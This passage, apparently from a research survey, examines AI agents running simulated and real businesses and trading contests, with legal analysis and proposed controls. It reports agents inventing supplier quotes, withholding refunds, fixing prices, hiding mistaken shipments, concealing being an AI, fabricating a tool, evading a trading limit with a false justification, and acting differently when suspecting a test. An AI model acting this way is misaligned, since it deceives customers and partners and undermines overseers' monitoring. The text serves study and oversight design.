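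These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model joined. An agent that joins 20 truces and breaks 11 is more reliable than one that joins two and breaks both. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol itself suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Cartels and broken truces have opposite effects on customers, so it is also odd to count them as the same kind of misconduct. In the example with two soda machines, customers pay $2.50 as long as the sellers keep their agreement, and less once one of them breaks it. Breaking the agreement is dishonest toward the other seller, but competition authorities would welcome it. A model that never broke a truce could be more honest than Opus 5 but harm customers more.

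Unpaid refunds are a simpler case, since they always hurt the customer. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and effort with no clear penalty. If both figures cover all six games, Opus 5 paid about $108 less in refunds per game than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still finished about $400 behind.

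TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. That statement covers the model's conduct in general, so it is compatible with a high rate of deception in the one setting Andon Labs tested, a long business game in which lying saves money.

### The September games

In September, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 alone six times each, then had them compete in four Arena games. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reports that none of the three colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

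All three models deceived suppliers, however, and some of the clearest examples come from solo runs. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to give it a discount. It then told a second supplier that the first charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price, 26% below the real one. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another was charging $2.45 when the real price was $2.55.

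Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could read at that moment, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This strict definition makes the examples convincing but probably leaves out some lies.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from the suppliers that had sent them by mistake.

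Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but Andon Labs found no deception in its behavior. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers but refused every chance to fix prices. Lying and collusion therefore seem to be separate habits in these models, which is one more reason not to treat price fixing as a sign that an agent would tamper with files.

### What the rivals changed

The table lists models whose conduct the published accounts tie to one of the two settings.

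| Conduct | Alone | With rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to suppliers | Opus 4.6, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | Opus 4.7 |
| Leaving refunds unpaid | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 5 |
| Fixing prices | Impossible | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 |
| Breaking a truce | Impossible | Opus 5 (11 times), GPT-5.6 Sol (2), Kimi K3 (1) |
| Lying to rivals | Impossible | Grok 4.7 |

The first two rows show that agents lie and withhold refunds even without a rival. The other three show that rivals create new kinds of misconduct, which is true almost by definition. Comparing the rates of lying and withholding refunds with and without rivals would help most, because both settings include suppliers and customers. Andon Labs could calculate the rate of lying from its logs by applying its definition of a lie to every supplier negotiation and comparing the share that contain one in each setting.

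Even that comparison would need a correction for difficulty. Every model with a published result in both settings earned less when it had rivals.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
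| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

A researcher could correct for this by adding a solo version with fewer customers, so that an honest agent earns about as much as in the Arena.

The agents did all of this through actions the software permitted. The published accounts describe emails, prices and payments, but no agent editing its bank balance or breaking into a rival's machine. Unless the full logs show tampering, both Vending-Bench tests are evidence about misconduct within a simulation's rules.

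### Whether honest agents can win

Honesty doesn't seem to be a serious handicap in these games. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, had the highest solo score in the September comparison, $15,515. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without lying, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 even though it paid far more in refunds.

There are counterexamples. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September despite its record with suppliers, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke two truces and still finished first. The winners and losers also differ in skill. According to Andon Labs, the best agents work steadily through the whole year and find good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by switching to better suppliers. An agent that does both can do well without lying. A fair test of whether lying helps would compare honest and dishonest runs of the same model.

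The honest wins show that agents can succeed at the task without cheating. An agent that invents a supplier's quote could have bought its sodas honestly and still made thousands of dollars, so its lies are harder to excuse as a last resort than the file tampering of an agent that has no legitimate way to beat Stockfish at chess.

### Whether simulated misconduct counts

Critics of these results have argued that the models were just following instructions. An agent told to do whatever it takes, and judged only on its bank balance, could reasonably conclude that its employer doesn't care about refunds. Human employees would also feel pressure from such an instruction, but few would take it as permission to break the law.

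The main reply is that other models pursued the same goal without lying, so the instruction doesn't force an agent to deceive anyone. But it may still have encouraged the agents that did, just as the wording of a chess prompt greatly changed how often GPT-6 Astra cheated. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence that forbids false statements and price agreements, then measuring how much misconduct remains. In another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behavior in every model tested, according to TechRepublic.

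A second complaint is that the tests hold AI agents to a higher standard than people, since human buyers often exaggerate and some of the simulated suppliers are swindlers themselves. Andon Labs accepts part of this. It treats asking for a very low price as ordinary negotiation, and objects only when an agent invents facts to support its request. That distinction seems right, because a supplier that matches a competitor's quote is relying on the quote being real. The complaint is even weaker for price fixing, which is also illegal between human firms.

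The most serious objection is that the agents know nobody gets hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation. If these agents were treating the task as a game, as a person might play a ruthless landlord in Monopoly, their conduct would be weak evidence of how they would treat real customers.

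The agents didn't apply this defense consistently. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and formed cartels, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct, since soft deception is harder to spot than fraud. It warns against reading too much into a single evaluation, and the idea needs its own experiment, such as one that keeps the harm constant and varies how visible it is.

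The defense also works only if an agent can reliably tell a simulation from the real world, which Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance for Claude can be hard. Emails from real customers look much like those from simulated ones, so an agent that behaves badly whenever it believes its customers are fake will sometimes mistreat real ones.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make an agent more ruthless. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) described a solo run in which Claude Fable 5.2 wondered all year whether it was being tested. It recalled details from the benchmark's published paper, such as each product's set sensitivity to price. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

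Test awareness therefore makes both good and bad conduct in Vending-Bench harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 may have rejected about thirty chances to collude because it disapproved of cartels, or because it suspected that someone was watching for collusion. Repeating the same games is unlikely to show which, because models can now remember the benchmark from their training text. Andon Labs could simulate a business that no published paper describes, keep the same suppliers, customers and rivals, and check whether the agents still lie to suppliers and agree on prices.

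## What this means for agents in real markets

An agent in Vending-Bench can reason that its customers are fake, but some companies have put agents in charge of real shops and real money. In published accounts of these deployments, agents lied, came close to breaking the law and, in one case, evaded a trading limit. None of the accounts describes an agent attacking a competitor. This is only weakly reassuring because most of the agents had no competitor, and the rest had no obvious way to reach a competitor's systems.

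### Shops run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent called Claudius ran small shops in offices in San Francisco, New York and London. It came close to breaking the law at least twice, though neither episode involved a rival. Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to lock in a January price for a large order of onions, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law bans. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. Other employees stepped in each time.

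Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of technology companies, with more than 500 users. A GPT-5 agent claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when an employee doubted this, the agent made up the tool's name and settings. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, invented a four-person pricing team and, another time, a safety inspection report.

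Nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found in the live vending machines was meant to please a customer. In the simulated Vending-Bench, agents lied mostly to save money. The live machines ran on older models, so the difference may have little to do with whether the customers were real.

Andon Labs watched these agents much more closely than most tournament organizers do. Staff read almost every customer conversation, and other language models scanned the agents' reasoning and tool calls for misconduct. These automated monitors checked only a short stretch of text at a time, which often wasn't enough to determine whether a statement was true, so staff also ran periodic reviews of longer records. In one deployment, three agents worked together for months, and neither of the two junior agents tried to overrule or sidestep the third, their chief executive. But these agents shared a business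 and weren't competing with each other.

Andon Labs later put agents in charge of whole stores. Luna, the agent running Andon Market in San Francisco, hid from some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, adds that Luna lied about what it had done and surveilled employees. Luna competed with other employers for workers, so its silence could count as misconduct under competition, but an employer with no competitors could have the same motive. The agent at a café in Stockholm mostly made mistakes. For example, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

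Agents have also bargained with each other over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents representing 69 employees agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000, and no human approved the deals. Buyers sometimes bid against each other, though Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they earned or paid after Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic measured prices and satisfaction, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction made agents less honest.

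### Trading contests with real money

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, gives each model $10,000 to trade. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the six models in the first season traded cryptocurrency derivatives and could only open, hold or close a position. They had no command line or browser, so they could not have tampered with a rival's account or the record of their own profits.

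Gemini 2.5 Flash did get around a limit in a test before the launch. Nof1 had temporarily banned more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The agent's reasoning contained complaints about the ban, and the agent broke up the sequence with a command for changing its trading plan, then went back to holding. The justification it gave for the new plan did not match its reasoning. The agent would have had the same reason to evade this rule without any competitors.

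The next season came close to a live comparison of trading with and without rivals. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) lists four contests, each with the same eight models trading US stocks. In one, the models could see their own rank and the others' results. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 had its best result in that contest, and that only 6 of the 32 accounts across the four contests made a profit.

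Neither article mentions rule-breaking or a search for it. The contest with visible rankings had only eight accounts, so even a search that found no rule-breaking would prove little. The design would be useful with more accounts, prompts that are identical apart from the rankings, and a trading limit that agents are able to break.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 3,505 agents traded 12 tokens for 21 days with their users' money. The agents could not message each other, but each trade changed the market the others saw. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour.

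These agents all ran on the same model and read the same market data, so they could easily have reached the same decision separately, though the same rush by human traders might look like a conspiracy. The agents also didn't always trade in the same direction, since 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

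The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market. The best field evidence on automated competitors therefore comes from older pricing software that doesn't use language models.

Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites their finding that profit margins rose by about 36% in areas with two or three stations, although the programs had no way to communicate. Margins there rose only when every local station had adopted the software, and stations with no local competitor saw no such rise.

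That last result provides the solo baseline that most research on AI agents lacks. If the software had simply been better at finding profitable prices, a station without competitors should have gained too. However, the study is observational, and the stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer the dates from sudden changes in pricing behavior. Higher prices are also not evidence of tampering or sabotage, and the stations may have broken no law.

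### How real markets differ from simulations

Human approval is probably the most useful protection in the live shops. Someone copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got one, because a person had to approve the final purchase. In the simulated Arena, every message and payment took effect without review.

Real companies also keep their files on separate computers. To sabotage a competitor, an agent would have to break in, whereas the agents on Anthropic's shared server started with access to the same machine. This separation offers less protection on shared platforms such as online marketplaces. It also offers less protection against more skilled agents, and agents have already broken into outside companies when they had no rival.

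Real penalties should discourage misconduct as well, if they are large enough. In the earlier example of two soda machines, a price agreement is worth $43.50 a day to each seller, or about $15,900 a year. If the authorities catch one cartel in ten, the fine has to exceed $159,000 before the agreement stops being profitable. But the owner pays the fine, so it affects the agent only if the owner changes the agent's instructions or access, or if the agent already avoids illegal acts.

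When an agent has an identifiable owner, victims can also sue that owner and regulators can question them. At Andon Market, the agent selects the workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them.

Other differences could raise the risk. Real businesses run for a long time, and the longest-running agents in Barton and colleagues' market went through more than 6,000 decision cycles. Over that many cycles, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule in each cycle gives about a 45% chance of at least one violation. Real markets also have no known final day, which removes one theoretical reason for a cartel to fall apart.

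Supervision gets harder as deployments grow. Andon Labs could read nearly every customer conversation because it had only seven machines, and it still could not read everything the agents wrote. Owners also have less reason than researchers to look for misconduct, especially if it earns them money. A company that keeps whichever agent makes the most profit could end up favoring agents that fix prices, even if it never asked them to.

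### Price agreements and parallel pricing

Whether matching prices are legal depends heavily on how they came to match. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if the prices are reasonable. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. Parallel pricing, in which each firm watches the others and decides for itself, is generally lawful unless there is further evidence of coordination.

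If real firms had sent the Arena emails that set a minimum price, those emails would be strong evidence of an agreement. The German petrol stations' conduct looks more like parallel pricing, even though their customers also paid more.

Shared software falls between these cases. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a US appeals court ruled that hotels in Las Vegas did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The US Department of Justice was stricter with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would require any private data used to train its models to be at least 12 months old.

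California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The law's definition of such an algorithm covers software that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. A court may have to decide whether this includes a language model that runs the agents of two different shops.

### Unauthorized access and damage

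The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what the user is allowed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. A separate provision bans intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly distinguishes unauthorized access from acts that impair a computer.

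The table applies these rules to conduct from the experiments, supposing that real companies had been involved.

| Conduct | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|
| Sellers' agents agree on a minimum price by email | Illegal price fixing |
| Agents keep prices high by watching each other | Usually lawful without more evidence of coordination |
| An agent gets past a barrier to read a rival's code | Unauthorized access |
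| An agent disables a rival's program on a server they both may use | Possibly unauthorized damage, even if the access was allowed |
| An agent invents a competitor's quote to get a discount | Possibly fraud or misrepresentation |

A user's permission may not be enough to make an agent's access lawful. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

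### Who answers for an agent's act

Under current law, responsibility falls on people and companies, because an AI agent cannot be a defendant. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's direction, and state that a firm can't escape liability by blaming the algorithm. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

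An AI agent's owner may be liable even for conduct the owner has forbidden. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's antitrust conviction even though its human purchasing agent had acted against instructions. Courts might not extend that reasoning directly to software, because a leading summary of US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it.

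It is harder to hold an owner responsible for an agent's hacking. The criminal offenses generally require intent or knowledge, so if an agent breaks into a rival's system against its owner's wishes, there may be no human with the required state of mind. The victim could still sue the owner for negligence, for example if the owner gave the agent far more access than its job required.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, already provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms. Anthropic therefore went too far when it wrote in *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The uncertainty is mostly about how to apply existing rules on intent and agreement, and how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the company that uses the model.

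### Limiting what agents can reach

Blocking agents' access to test files and the scorer is the best-supported way to prevent tampering. It nearly ended successful cheating among Zhong and colleagues' coding agents, but it also made them somewhat worse at honest work. A contest could reduce this effect by giving agents practice tests that do not affect the score.

Barton and colleagues used the same principle with real money. Their agents could submit trades but could not withdraw funds or change their own settings, and software checked every trade against size limits and other rules before it went through. The study shows that tight restrictions are practical at scale. It had no comparison group with looser access, so it can't show how many violations the restrictions prevented.

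An agent is harder to restrict when its job requires more freedom. A trading agent can work with three commands, but an agent that administers a server or writes code needs general-purpose tools. Securing a sandbox for those tools can take a lot of code, as it did in LLM Skirmish, and the agent may keep trying to do what the sandbox blocks.

### Rules, complaints and threats

Stating limits in the goal is easy, and researchers have tested it many times with very uneven results. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested it on collusion, in a simulation where two firms each chose how much of several products to sell and could collude by dividing the products between them. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion.

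Severe collusion fell from 45 of 90 runs (50%) to 5 of 90 (5.6%) when the simulation enforced the rules. A program compared the public market results with a published list of violations, applied penalties and recorded each decision. The experiment tested the list, the penalties and the record only together, so it can't show which of them was essential. Fines may have worked better here than in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town because the firms' only aim was profit.

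Such enforcement requires someone who can see the whole market and impose fines. A contest organizer or an online marketplace could do this, but a single shop could not. Wrongly penalizing honest firms would be another drawback.

The wording of a limit can also backfire. Barton and colleagues told agents roughly how often to refrain from trading, and the agents treated these loose guides as targets. Agents on the most active setting then traded less often (8.3% of cycles) than agents on the middle setting (10.7%). In other tests before the launch, agents cited rules that did not exist in 57% of their decisions to sell, and edits to the prompt cut this to 3%. Having software enforce important numerical limits is safer than relying on the prompt.

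Answering complaints is mostly untested. The complaints in the Arena went unanswered, and no one has published a version in which a manager investigates them. In the closest test, Zhong and colleagues let coding agents stop and ask for human help, which greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

An agent's work can also suffer when staff don't respond. In a live incident at one of Andon Labs' shops, customers wanted refunds that only the staff could pay, and the staff did not respond for some time. The chief executive agent filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear" crisis and created meaningless tasks, though it took no harmful action. Answering promptly takes staff time, and someone would have to check the evidence behind complaints, because a competitive agent could file false ones to get a rival suspended.

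The case for dropping threats of elimination is weaker, because they had little effect on cheating in the solo experiments that included them. In the Amazon cart incident, an employee warned the agent that it might be shut down. The agent stopped offering to use the imaginary tool but never admitted that the tool did not exist.

An experiment loses almost nothing by leaving out an unnecessary threat, and its results become easier to interpret. But a business simulation can't remove every threat and stay realistic, because real companies go bankrupt.

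### Private channels and logs

The experiments in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, which compared sellers with and without a channel for private messages, directly support restricting such messages to curb collusion. Using a variety of models is less dependable, since mixed groups of sellers were not always less likely to collude than groups running on one model.

Closing the channel would not have helped drivers in Germany, where margins rose without one. It would also remove a way to prevent harm. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating in Vaid's experiment, and the agents on Anthropic's shared server needed to communicate to make peace. A public channel that an organizer can read might keep most of these benefits, but rivals could also use it to announce prices to each other.

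*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns developers against training agents to avoid sending messages that the monitor flags, because the agents may learn to collude in less visible ways, such as through the timing or size of their bids.

Logging tool calls makes violations easier to find, but nobody seems to have tested whether logging alone reduces them. Agents may break fewer rules when they expect inspection. Some of the newer models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted unfair tools less often when the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, and the survey of trading agents reports that regulatory oversight reduced collusion in the double auction. Both results concern what agents believed about oversight, so a log they don't know about might not change their behavior.

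A log should record actions as well as reasoning. The same survey describes an experiment in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level, so a monitor that only checks whether an agent's reasoning is faithful would miss the harm. For each decision, Barton and colleagues stored the user's settings, the prompt, the reasoning, the attempted trade and the result together. An investigator can use such a record to tell whether a bad trade came from the user's instructions, the agent's mistake or a fault in the software.

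Their market produced 7.5 million of these records in three weeks. People can't read that many, and using other models to read them is expensive, so Andon Labs gave its automated monitors only short excerpts. Simple checks on tool calls, such as flagging every attempt to open another contestant's folder, would cost far less and would also catch failed attempts, which never show up in a contest's results or a shop's accounts.
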